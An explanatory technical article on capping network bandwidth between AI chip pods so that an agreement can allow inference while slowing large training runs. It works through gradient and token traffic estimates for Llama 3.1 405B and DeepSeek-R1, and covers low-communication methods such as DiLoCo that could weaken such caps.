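# Limiting the network links between AI chips to allow inference but not training

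## What AI chips send one another during training and inference

An interconnect limit is a cap on how much data per second can pass between a group of AI chips and everything outside that group. Several researchers propose such caps to enforce an agreement that forbids large new training runs but lets existing AI services continue. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, by computing on large amounts of data. Inference runs a finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce answers for users. Both run on the same chips in the same buildings, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by counting chips. But a large training run normally spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a much smaller group of chips can serve users by itself. A cap set between the data rates that these two uses require would leave the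 service intact and slow the training run, ideally by a factor of about a hundred, until it was not worth attempting.

The idea goes back to Kulp and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that manufacturers build AI chips into a "fixed set", a small group with fast internal links that nobody could easily connect to other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted it to chips already in use, using different network equipment and physical inspections, with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, have since built a small prototype. Some people in the industry now want tools of this general sort too. Employees of the leading AI companies ask the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes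 necessary, in a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (reported by Nolan, 2026, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Writers on such agreements call the two sides the prover and the verifier, terms that come from cryptography. The prover, which may be a company or a state, owns the chips and claims to follow the rule. The verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government, checks the claim. In the procedure that Sarbakysh and Moskvin set out, the verifier proposes a cap and supplies monitoring software. The prover installs the software and vouches that its readings cover every link and that nobody has tampered with them. The verifier then compares the readings with the cap. nacicankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the prover wants to protect its confidential data, while the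 verifier wants assurance that the prover cannot evade the checks. A cap suits these aims fairly well, since the verifier needs to know how much data crosses a boundary, not what the data contain.

### The links and their speeds

Engineers usually state network speeds in bits per second (Mb/s, Gb/s, Tb/s) and the speeds of memory and of links inside a rack in bytes per second (MB/s, GB/s, TB/s). One byte is eight bits, so 1 Mb/s equals 125 KB/s, and 1 MB/s equals 8 Mb/s. The proposals use both units. Scher and Thiergart offer 1 Mb/s in each direction as an illustrative cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend a threshold of 1 to 10 Mb/s in one place and a hard limit of 1 MB/s in another. Those figures are compatible, since 1 MB/s falls near the top of the range, but anyone who misread 1 MB/s as 1 Mb/s would build a cap eight times as strict as the one Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

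Some hardware specifications also give bytes where they should give bits. NVIDIA lists the network speed of its current system as 1.6 Tb/s per chip, but StorageReview lists 1.6 TB/s for the same part, and one of NVIDIA's own tables uses GB/s instead of Gb/s. Speeds are also easy to miscompare because NVIDIA's headline figure for links inside a rack adds up traffic in both directions, while network speeds by convention count only one.

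An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU, built for the arithmetic of AI models. In NVIDIA's current generation, Vera Rubin, each GPU has up to 288 GB of its own memory, which it can read at up to 22 TB/s. Each server is a tray that holds four GPUs, and a rack of these trays holds 72. Inside the rack, a network called NVLink lets every GPU exchange data with every other at 3.6 TB/s, or 1.8 TB/s each way. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the total for one rack at 260 TB/s. Because any pair of GPUs gets the same speed, software can treat the rack as one large accelerator.

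Each GPU has 1.6 Tb/s (200 GB/s) of network bandwidth for traffic that leaves the rack, about a ninth of what NVLink carries in one direction. NVIDIA joins eight racks, or 576 GPUs, into a unit it calls a SuperPOD, and customers can combine SuperPODs into clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two Google chips, one mainly for training and one mainly for serving users. The training chip reads its memory at about 6.5 TB/s, and direct chip-to-chip links join 9,600 of them into what Google calls a superpod. The serving chip reads memory faster, at about 8.6 TB/s, but its groups have at most 1,152 chips. A separate network named Virgo connects more than 134,000 training chips, with up to 47 petabits per second (47,000 Tb/s) between one half of the cluster and the other. In the literature on interconnect limits, a "pod" has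 no fixed size. It is any group of chips with fast links to one another that an agreement treats as one unit, with the cap applied to the unit's links to the outside.

Comparatively little traffic crosses the outermost layer, the edge of the data centre, where user requests come in and answers go out. nacicankaya estimates that a unit of 256 older H100 GPUs serving a chatbot at full capacity produces about 385,000 output tokens (pieces of text, usually parts of words) per second, or 0.77 Gb/s at 250 bytes per token. A building with 200,000 such GPUs would send out roughly 600 Gb/s, less than the network link of a single Rubin GPU can carry. The estimate covers only text answers, and nacicankaya allows for actual traffic a hundred times larger when costing equipment for the edge.

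### One training step

During training, the chips repeat one short procedure many thousands of times. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published how it trained the model and Scher and Thiergart base their calculations on those figures. The model's 405 billion weights are far too many for one chip, so Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 H100 GPUs and trained many copies in parallel.

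At the start of a step, every copy of the model holds the same weights. Each copy takes its own 16 passages of training data, each 8,192 tokens long. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the model's layers in order, and the last layer predicts the next token at each position. A single number, the loss, measures how far the predictions were from the actual text.

The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers, called the gradient, has one entry per weight, so it is about as large as the model, however much text the copy has just processed.

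By this point each copy has a different gradient, since each has seen different text. Call them g₁, g₂ and so on up to g_N for N copies. An operation named all-reduce computes their average,

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

and delivers it to every copy. In the simplest form of the weight update, each copy then replaces its weights w with w − η·ḡ, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice developers use more elaborate update rules, but the principle is the same: identical weights plus an identical average give identical new weights. And because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, the N copies have together done exactly what one enormous copy would have done with all of the text. For Llama the whole batch came to 16 million tokens and a step took 6.2 seconds, which implies something near 128 copies and 16,000 GPUs.

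The all-reduce is the part of the training step that a cap would obstruct, and it can be done in several ways. In the simplest, every copy of the model sends its gradient to a central server and gets the average back, so each copy sends and receives one gradient's worth of data. The server has to handle the traffic of all the copies at once, so developers often arrange the copies in a ring instead. Each of the N copies cuts its gradient into N slices and passes slices to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sums on. After N − 1 rounds, each copy holds the finished total for one slice, and after another N − 1 rounds, every copy has all the finished slices. Each copy sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, or nearly twice that size when N is large, but no single machine becomes a bottleneck. Scher and Thiergart assume a central server in their calculations, which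 is the cautious choice because it gives a lower estimate of the traffic that training needs. Some NVIDIA switches can also do part of the addition inside the network, which NVIDIA says cuts all-reduce traffic by up to half.

None of these methods avoids the basic amount of data that each copy has to send. Adding more copies or giving each copy less text does not reduce it.

Fully sharded data parallelism, a common variant that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used for their test runs, saves memory but needs even more traffic. No group of chips stores the complete set of weights between steps. The chips collect the missing weights from one another during the forward pass and distribute sums of gradients during the backward pass.

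Developers can avoid some of the delay by sending the first parts of the gradient while the chips are still computing the rest. But if the network is too slow, the chips finish their arithmetic and sit idle until the averaged gradient arrives. This is why builders of training clusters spend heavily on networks. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, engineers based the bandwidth targets for Virgo on the needs of training models with a trillion weights.

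### One inference request

An inference request starts when a user's text, the prompt, reaches one copy of a finished model. Inference involves no backward pass, gradient or update. It has two phases, which use the hardware quite differently.

In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together in one or a few forward passes. For each token, every layer produces two sets of intermediate numbers, called keys and values, which the model will use when it processes later tokens. The chips store them in the KV cache so that the model can continue the text without reprocessing it. The cache grows with every token, and for long documents or conversations it can take up a large share of a chip's memory.

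The second phase, decoding, produces the answer one token at a time. Each token needs a forward pass, which uses the weights and the cache and adds one entry to the cache. Decoding is slow mainly because the chips must read the weights from memory for each pass, rather than because of the arithmetic. A Rubin GPU with full memory could read all 288 GB at 22 TB/s about 76 times per second, which would limit any one conversation to roughly 76 tokens per second. One pass can serve many users at once, so the chip's total output is much higher. An operator can speed up a single answer by splitting the model across several chips, so that each chip reads only its share.

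Prefill and decoding differ so much that large operators often run them on separate hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose figures nacicankaya uses, runs prefill on groups of 4 servers and decoding on groups of 18. Each prefill server takes in about 73,700 tokens per second, including tokens already cached, and each decoding server puts out about 14,800. After prefill, the KV cache has to move from the prefill group to the decoding group. NVIDIA also sells a storage system that keeps petabytes of KV cache on shared flash memory, which a cluster's GPUs can read over the network.

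Inference sometimes sends bulk data from one group of chips to another. If a pod's boundary separated the prefill hardware from the decoding hardware, the cap would severely restrict these transfers. An operator would have to keep both phases of a request inside one pod or let the decoding chips recompute the cache, which takes extra computation. This constrains how the machines are arranged, but it doesn't require one complete copy of the model to exchange data with another.

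The pod finally sends out the answer as a stream of tokens. Most of the bytes in that stream are packaging around the text. By nacicankaya's count, the single token "Hello" takes 228 characters in the format that OpenAI uses to stream answers.

### Four ways to divide the work among chips

Training and inference both need more than one chip per model. Developers have four main methods of dividing the work among chips, and they usually combine several. A cap's effect on a workload depends on which method's traffic has to cross the capped links.

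In data parallelism, which the Llama example used, several copies of one model each train on their own data, and an all-reduce combines their gradients at every step.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying activations (the intermediate numbers for the tokens in progress) by a large matrix of weights. If one chip holds the left half of the matrix and another holds the right half, each can compute its half of the product alone. A second matrix usually follows, split into top and bottom halves. Each chip then gets a full-size partial result, and the two results must be added. This addition is again an all-reduce, but of activations rather than gradients for the weights. It typically happens twice per layer in the forward pass, and the computation cannot continue until it finishes. Developers therefore run tensor parallelism over the fastest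 links available, which in NVIDIA's systems are those inside a rack.

Pipeline parallelism keeps each layer whole and assigns consecutive layers to each chip or group of chips. Each group sends its activations to the next. Because data cross only the boundaries between groups, this method requires far less communication than tensor parallelism. In Llama 3.1 405B, a group sends 16,384 numbers to the next group for each token. In training, the same number of values also comes back for each token during the backward pass.

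In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places these experts on different chips. A small component called the router chooses the experts for each token, the token's activations travel to the chips holding those experts, and the results travel back. Since any chip may have to send data to any other at short notice, the traffic comes in bursts and is hard to plan for. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that Google gave its serving chip a new network layout largely for this reason, reducing the maximum number of hops between chips in a group of 1,024 from 16 to 7.

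| Method | What it divides | What the chips send | How often | Where developers use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The training data, among copies of the model | Gradients, about as large as the model | Once per training step | Training; copies that serve users exchange nothing |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices within each layer | Partial activations, which the chips add together | Typically twice per layer in each forward pass, and again in the backward pass | Training and inference |
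| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Activations of each token; in training also their gradients | At each boundary between groups of layers, for every pass | Training and inference |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer | Activations of each token, to its experts and back | In every mixture-of-experts layer, for every pass | Training and inference |

Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism all divide a single copy of a model among chips. They create heavy traffic during both training and inference, because a large model is hard to fit on one chip in either case. A cap on traffic between chips that share a copy would therefore severely slow inference too, so the proposals place the cap around a pod with room for at least one whole copy. Scher and Thiergart choose 128 chips for their example, the number Meta used for each copy of Llama in training.

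Developers ordinarily add pods to a training run through data parallelism, with one copy of the model in each pod, and the gradients then have to cross the capped links between pods. A developer could try to avoid this by using pipeline parallelism to split one very large model across many pods, so that activations cross the links instead. Scher and Thiergart analyze that case separately because activations are a smaller load than full gradients, though still much larger than the tokens a pod exchanges with users.

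The proposal relies on the fact that copies of a model need to exchange data with one another during training but not during inference. In ordinary training, all copies must have the same weights at the end of every step. If they stopped averaging their gradients, copy i would update its weights from w to w − η·gᵢ, where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is that copy's own gradient. The copies would diverge, and the developer would end up with many models, each with only a fraction of the training. Low-communication methods lengthen the interval between exchanges, sometimes to hundreds of steps, but the copies must still be reconciled eventually. Copies that serve users start from the same weights, which don't change, and each answers independently of the others. An operator could run them in different countries with no link between them, and users would see no difference.

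## The case for a limit: gradients are far larger than tokens

Scher and Thiergart calculated in 2024 that a pod helping to train Llama 3.1 405B has to send about 1.5 million times as much data per second as the same pod would take in as prompts if it served users. With 2026 figures for a newer model, the ratio falls to about 100,000. That is still a wide gap, but it would be much smaller for a developer trying to evade a cap, who would not train in the ordinary way.

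### Chips sold in fixed sets

The idea grew out of US export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, issued new controls on AI chips. In the same document, it invited proposals for technical features that would stop a buyer from combining large numbers of chips to train powerful models. BIS could then exempt chips with such a feature from the controls.

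In an example from BIS, a manufacturer could build up to 256 accelerators, together with ordinary processors and network cards, into one product. The accelerators would have fast links to one another, but the product would exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside it, in at least one direction. Limiting one direction is enough to obstruct data parallelism, which needs traffic both ways. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip, so that a device from elsewhere could not join. Buyers could still train small and medium-sized models.

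Kulp and colleagues took up the request in a January 2024 paper for the American research institute RAND, where they called such a product a fixed set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-wrote, describes how one could work. The manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only to the other chips in its pod. A root of trust, a small protected circuit used to verify the rest of the chip, confirms that the connections are genuine. If the chips detect altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, they stop working.

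This design suits exports because the seller usually cannot inspect a foreign data centre, and a restriction built into the product requires no visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a group of chip-producing states could sell network-limited chips to countries that would not be allowed normal ones. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, lists sale in fixed sets among the features that could help a chip earn a security certificate. Chips without a certificate would face tighter export controls.

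A permanent set is hard to maintain because some chips in a large cluster always fail and the owner has to replace them. The manufacturer needs a way to admit replacements without letting the owner add chips at will, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists as an open problem. The same paper offers an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data only with authorised chips, up to a maximum number that a regulator can change later. One way to build this is to encrypt all the traffic that leaves a chip and give the keys only to authorised chips. NVIDIA's H100 already has hardware for encrypting its connection to the rest of the server. An adjustable cap is more useful to an honest owner than a fixed set, but an attacker could target the channel that the regulator uses to change the cap.

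Both designs require new chips, so they would not restrict the accelerators that companies and governments already own. An agreement made in the next few years would have to cover those accelerators.

### Moving the limit into the network

Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, put the limit in the networking equipment instead. They propose a device with a physical switch that connects a pod to the rest of the data centre either very slowly, for example at 1 Mb/s, or at the speed of normal equipment, for example 400 Gb/s. Inspectors can see the switch's position in person or through a security camera. Unplugging cables would have much the same effect, but more crudely. Ordinary equipment would not be slow enough, since even a standard Ethernet cable usually carries at least 1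 Gb/s, a thousand times the 1 Mb/s in their example.

The device would need some development, but Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as high and expect it to take less than two years. However, the verifier gives up the main attraction of the fixed set, because somebody now has to enter the data centre, check that the device is the only way in or out of the pod, and make sure nobody tampered with the equipment before it arrived.

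A limit in the network is also much easier to reverse than one in the chip. If researchers found a safe way to conduct large training runs, the parties could restore full speed by changing some equipment. Governments may also be more willing to sign an agreement that does not permanently damage their hardware. But a government that left the agreement could recover its training capacity just as easily. Scher and Thiergart mention the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as the kind of reversal to expect. They doubt that chips with built-in limits would do much better over decades, because a state could build unrestricted chips of its own in that time.

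### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

To find out whether there is room for a cap, Scher and Thiergart deliberately estimated low for training and high for inference. Their pod is the group of 128 H100 GPUs that held one copy of Llama in training. Each of the 405 billion entries in the gradient takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, and the pod has to send and receive that many in every step of 6.2 seconds:

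405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB per step

810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

(They print 812 GB, which gives the same rate.)

For inference they count the tokens that enter and leave the pod. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, a number of 17 bits is enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 GPUs can process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. Scaled up to 128 GPUs, that makes 40,000:

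40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 680,000 bits per second = 85 KB/s.

The pod generates answers more slowly than it reads prompts. Meta's figure of about 1,000 tokens per second for 16 GPUs corresponds to 17 KB/s for the pod. Scher and Thiergart use the larger figure of 85 KB/s, which would apply if the pod did almost nothing but read prompts. Dividing 131 GB/s by 85 KB/s gives the ratio of 1.5 million.

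The weakest step is scaling from 16 GPUs to 128, because a larger pod may get more tokens per second out of each chip and companies publish little about their large inference clusters. To check the estimate, Scher and Thiergart calculated how fast tokens entered a pod during Llama's training, using measurements from pods of the right size. They got 45 KB/s, which is the same order of magnitude.

A short formula shows where the ratio comes from and what could change it. Let P be the number of weights, g the number of bits for each gradient entry, T the number of tokens a pod processes between one exchange and the next, and t the number of bits per token. Then gradient traffic exceeds token traffic by a factor of

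(P × g) / (T × t).

In Llama's training, each pod processed 131,072 tokens per step, so the factor is (405 billion × 16) / (131,072 × 17), or about 2.9 million. The factor falls to 1.5 million when compared with inference, because a pod reads prompts about twice as fast as it can train on text. It rises with larger models, because P grows. A developer who wants to evade the cap can compress the gradients, which lowers g, or exchange them less often, which raises T. An operator can also compress the tokens, which lowers t and lets the verifier set a stricter cap.

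### From 131 GB/s to a limit of 1 Mb/s

If developers under a cap trained the way Meta did, almost any cap between 85 KB/s and 131 GB/s would slow training without slowing inference. At the 1 GB/s in the BIS example, sending Llama's gradient would take 810 seconds instead of fitting into a 6.2-second step, so training would take about 130 times as long.

A developer facing such a delay would have good reason to send less data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suppose that low-communication training could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, a 10,000-fold reduction that they extrapolate from experiments on much smaller models. They describe the adjustment as rough and a large source of error. Under this assumption, the pod has to send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, so a cap of 1 GB/s would not slow the run.

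The last step is to choose how much delay is enough. No cap above zero makes training impossible, since the pods can always wait for the data to arrive. With the target slowdown of 100 times, the cap comes out at

13.1 MB/s ÷ 100 = 131 KB/s,

which Scher and Thiergart round to 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction. At that speed the 8.12 GB takes 18 hours to send, after roughly ten minutes of computation. A training run that would otherwise finish in three months would need about 26 years.

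The 1 Mb/s limit is only about one and a half times the 85 KB/s that the pod needs for inference. Allowing for better training methods reduces the initial factor of 1.5 million to about 150, and the target slowdown uses up most of that. Scher and Thiergart present the 1 Mb/s limit as an illustration and say that setting a real one would take extensive consultation with AI developers. They also suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. A pod that mostly generates long answers sends out little data, so the verifier could set its outgoing limit even lower.

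### Splitting one model across many pods

If a developer used pipeline parallelism to spread one very deep model over many pods, the capped links would carry activations instead of full gradients. In Llama, the activations for one token are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, about 15,000 times as much data as the 17 bits that identify the token. That ratio is much smaller than 1.5 million, so Scher and Thiergart checked whether a 1 Mb/s limit would still be low enough to prevent training.

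In their example the owner of 128 pods, with 128 H100s in each, claims to run inference but secretly trains a model 128 times as deep as Llama. To save bandwidth, the owner has designed an unusually narrow model, with only 5,000 activations per token. Each token then needs 5,000 × 16 = 80,000 bits at every boundary between pods, and a link of 1 Mb/s can carry

1,000,000 ÷ 80,000 = 12.5 tokens per second.

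Meta's training run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second on a similar number of GPUs. Even if compression and other improvements made the activations 100 times smaller, the pipeline would reach only 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

This comparison makes the cap look more effective than it is, because the imagined model is much larger than Llama. If each slice requires as much computation as the whole of Llama, the same GPUs could process only about 21,000 tokens per second without any cap. Compared with that rate, the cap slows the compressed run by much less than a factor of 100. The slowdown is 17-fold, or 34-fold after counting the gradients that each pod must also send back to the previous one.

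The conclusion still holds, but the reason is that a model also needs a great deal of data. At 1,250 tokens per second, the pipeline would process about 39 billion tokens in a year. Llama's training run processed that many in a little over four hours. Making the model shallower would not help, because the maximum speed depends on how many activations each token has, regardless of the number of layers.

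Future designs could still allow more training over the same bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart note that activations might be compressed much further in sparser models, and that the number of activations per token grows more slowly than the total size of a model. Ryabinin and colleagues have already used a related method to train models with a billion weights over 500 Mb/s links, so a useful cap probably has to be well below hundreds of megabits per second.

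### Loading the model

A cap this strict also hinders ordinary inference. Before a pod can serve anyone, its operator has to copy the model's weights into it, and the weights are as large as a gradient. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama's 810 GB of weights takes about 75 days, and the operator would have to repeat this for every new version of the model.

Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to the fast setting occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, to load the model. At 400 Gb/s this takes about 16 seconds. Dishonest operators could also exchange gradients then, but they would have to wait a long time between exchanges. In 48 hours a pod could complete nearly 28,000 training steps if each took as long as Llama's, whereas the experiments behind the 10,000-fold allowance used at most 500 steps between exchanges.

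Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the same problem when they loaded models in their prototype. They suggest other remedies, such as judging a pod by its total traffic over a longer period or making exceptions for rare bursts. The allowed total would have to be large, because loading 810 GB every two days averages 4.7 MB/s. That is nearly 40 times the 1 Mb/s limit and more than a third of what low-communication training needs in the example above.

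A more secure remedy is a fast setting that works only for incoming data, which would speed up model loading and keep the cap on outgoing gradients. A pod loading a model has to receive the weights but doesn't have to send anything comparable back, whereas a pod in a training run must also send out its updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also propose that the operator first copy the weights to a server that the verifier trusts. The server would confirm that the transfer is allowed and then pass the weights to the pod. This is a tighter check, but it weakens one of the main arguments for a cap, which is that the prover can keep its weights away from the verifier.

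### The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1

Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a new estimate in July 2026 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient is 1.34 TB. They assume that a training step lasts 10 seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, and count both the data a pod sends and the data it receives. This gives about 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹, or 100 GB/s.

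The inference estimate is for a pod of 72 GPUs, each running at 10,000 tokens per second, which is near the upper end of what the research firm SemiAnalysis has measured for this model. At two bytes per token, the pod needs 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes per second, or about 1.4 MB/s.

The table compares the two estimates, counting traffic in one direction only. Scher and Thiergart made a 10,000-fold allowance for low-communication training, and the last two rows apply it to DeepSeek-R1 as well.

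| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pod | 128 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Size of the gradient | 810 GB | 1.34 TB |
| Length of a training step | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Traffic for ordinary training | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Tokens per second in inference | 40,000 | 720,000 |
| Traffic for inference | 85 KB/s (0.7 Mb/s) | 1.4 MB/s (about 11 Mb/s) |
| Ratio of training to inference | 1.5 million | 93,000 |
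| Traffic for low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s |
| Ratio of low-communication training to inference | 154 | 9 |

The training figures are nearly identical, but the inference figure has risen about 17-fold because each GPU now produces far more tokens. This is partly due to better hardware and software, and partly because DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a small fraction of the weights, while the gradient still covers all of them.

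With two bytes per token, this pod needs about 11 Mb/s. That is eleven times the 2024 limit of 1 Mb/s, under which the pod could use less than a tenth of its capacity. It would also slightly exceed the range of 1 to 10 Mb/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend, as well as their hard limit of 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s). Not every pod would run this fast, but inference speeds have risen quickly, and an agreement would also have to accommodate the hardware of the next few years.

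The verifier could raise the cap to 11 Mb/s. Ordinary training would still be impractical, since a single exchange of gradients would take more than ten days. But low-communication training would take only about nine times as long, so the three-month run would take a little over two years, which a determined government might accept.

The operator could instead compress the tokens. Fitting 720,000 tokens per second into 10 Mb/s means shrinking each token to about 14 bits, which ordinary compression software should manage easily. Fitting them into 1 Mb/s is much harder, because it leaves only 1.4 bits per token. Scher and Thiergart think that less than one bit per token is likely achievable, which would bring the pod's needs below 0.72 Mb/s and restore the original limit, but they mention this only in passing. Compression that strong would probably require a language model on both sides of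 the link. Each copy would predict the next token, and the link would carry only the information needed to correct the prediction. Running such a model at 720,000 tokens per second would take a lot of computing power, some of it outside the pod.

There are simpler ways to save bandwidth. The limit applies to each direction separately, so if the 10,000 tokens per second include both prompts and answers, neither direction has to carry all of them. The operator could also avoid resending text that the pod already holds, such as earlier parts of a conversation. Most importantly, the operator would have to add the usual packaging to answers only after they leave the pod. At the 250 bytes per token that nacicankaya assumes for streamed answers, 720,000 tokens per second would take 180 MB/s, over 13 times what low-communication training needs. Inference therefore needs less bandwidth than a well-disguised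 training run only if operators reorganise their traffic.

### Privacy, cost and simplicity

Supporters also favour a cap because the prover has to reveal little. Scher and Thiergart count a developer's algorithms, weights and data as its most sensitive information, and the verifier needs none of them to check the position of a switch or read a traffic counter. The amount of traffic may still reveal something about the model or its use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider that risk easy to reduce, and point out that the prover can encrypt everything that passes through the device, since the cap works the same way on encrypted data. For two governments that distrust each other, this is probably the strongest practical argument for the method, because many other checks would require one side to show its code to the other's inspectors.

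The cost depends on which version the parties choose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install software that monitors and limits traffic in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment. They concede that the prover could easily falsify the readings, so this version works only where some trust already exists. Scher and Thiergart have hostile states in mind and expect higher costs, for inspectors and possibly for expensive physical security. They think the switching equipment would be cheap to develop, because it needs only small changes to existing technology.

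Scher and Thiergart expect well-chosen limits to affect text services very little. Images, audio and video are harder to accommodate because they involve much more data than text. In the 2026 prototype, image generation on just a few GPUs reached peaks of about 700 KB/s, more than five times the 1 Mb/s limit. They suggest confining such work to certain pods under closer supervision. If that failed, the agreement might have to prohibit it, which they consider potentially acceptable given what is at stake.

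A cap is also simple. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that a mechanism with few parts gives attackers fewer openings and engineers fewer chances to make a serious mistake, and that politicians and the public can understand it without technical training. AI companies already have some experience with a similar measure. Anthropic, for example, limits the traffic that leaves its systems so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights. Preventing theft requires a different speed limit, because a ten-hour transfer may be slow enough to ruin a training run but still lets a thief copy the model overnight. But much of the monitoring equipment could serve both purposes. A company could start by publishing its own traffic readings voluntarily, and a regulator could later require the readings and send inspectors to check them.

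## The objection that training can communicate far less

The 1 Mb/s limit depends on Scher and Thiergart's rough allowance for better training methods, a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic. Developers have since moved towards that figure for reasons unrelated to a cap. Large companies want to combine distant data centres, and smaller groups want to pool computers over the ordinary internet. In March 2026 one of these smaller groups described a model with 72.7 billion weights that it had trained over the internet. If the methods improve enough, a pod in a training run will need no more bandwidth than a pod that serves users, and a cap could no longer slow training without also slowing inference.

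### How DiLoCo works

Most of this work builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). DiLoCo divides training into rounds. At the start of a round, every pod holds the same weights w. Each pod then trains its own copy on its own data for H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. H can be several hundred.

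By the end of the round, pod i has its own weights wᵢ. It subtracts them from the weights it started with:

Δᵢ = w − wᵢ

The result is the pseudo-gradient, or simply the pod's update. It contains the net effect of all H steps, but it still has one entry per weight, so it is no larger than the gradient from a single step. The pods average their updates, as they would average gradients in ordinary training:

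Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

The last part of the round is the outer update. Subtracting Δ from w would simply give the average of all the pods' weights. DiLoCo works better with momentum, a running total m of past updates that strengthens any change that recurs from round to round:

m ← β·m + Δ

w ← w − α·(Δ + β·m)

Here β sets how slowly old updates fade, and α sets the size of the outer step. Every pod receives the new w, and the next round begins. The pods exchange data once per round instead of H times, so traffic falls by a factor of H.

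Ordinary data parallelism exactly matches the training of one enormous copy, but DiLoCo does not, because after the first inner step each pod computes its gradients from slightly different weights. Only experiments can show how much this difference matters.

The first experiments used small models. DiLoCo trained a model with 150 million weights to a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 15.02, using eight workers and 500 inner steps. Ordinary training with the same data and computation reached 15.30. Using 1,000 inner steps instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 took eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

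In this original form, the link is idle for most of the round and then has to carry everything at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments, and the pods exchange different fragments at different steps. Each fragment still crosses the link once every H steps, so the total traffic is unchanged, but the peak is much lower. The pods also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. This helps a developer under a cap because the pods can use the slow link continuously.

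*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange further. The pods have similar rather than identical weights after each round, and part of the mixing happens in the background.

### Compressing the updates

A pod can also shrink each update by using fewer bits for each entry or by sending only some of the entries. Reducing the bits per entry alone soon reaches a limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model with two billion weights. Going from 16 bits per entry to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and going to 1 bit raised it by 83%.

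Error feedback makes stronger compression possible. Each pod keeps a buffer e of everything it has not yet sent. At the end of a round it adds the new update to the buffer, sends the largest entries in rounded form, and keeps the rest:

a = β·e + Δᵢ

s = the largest entries of a, rounded to a few bits

e ← a − s

Suppose one weight's entry is 0.2 in every round, the pod sends only values above 0.5, and β is 0.95. The stored value is 0.2 after the first round, 0.39 after the second and 0.57 after the third, when the pod sends it. Small changes that persist are therefore sent eventually.

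*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien et al., 2025) combines error feedback with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo. The method drops the outer momentum because the error-feedback buffer has much the same effect. In a test on a model with 512 million weights, using eight workers and 15 inner steps between exchanges, each worker sent about 3% of the entries in its update, at 2 bits each. This reduced the update from 1.02 GB to 17 MB. Because the workers also exchanged updates less often, they sent almost 900 times less data overall. The final loss was 2.70, against 2.69 for ordinary training.

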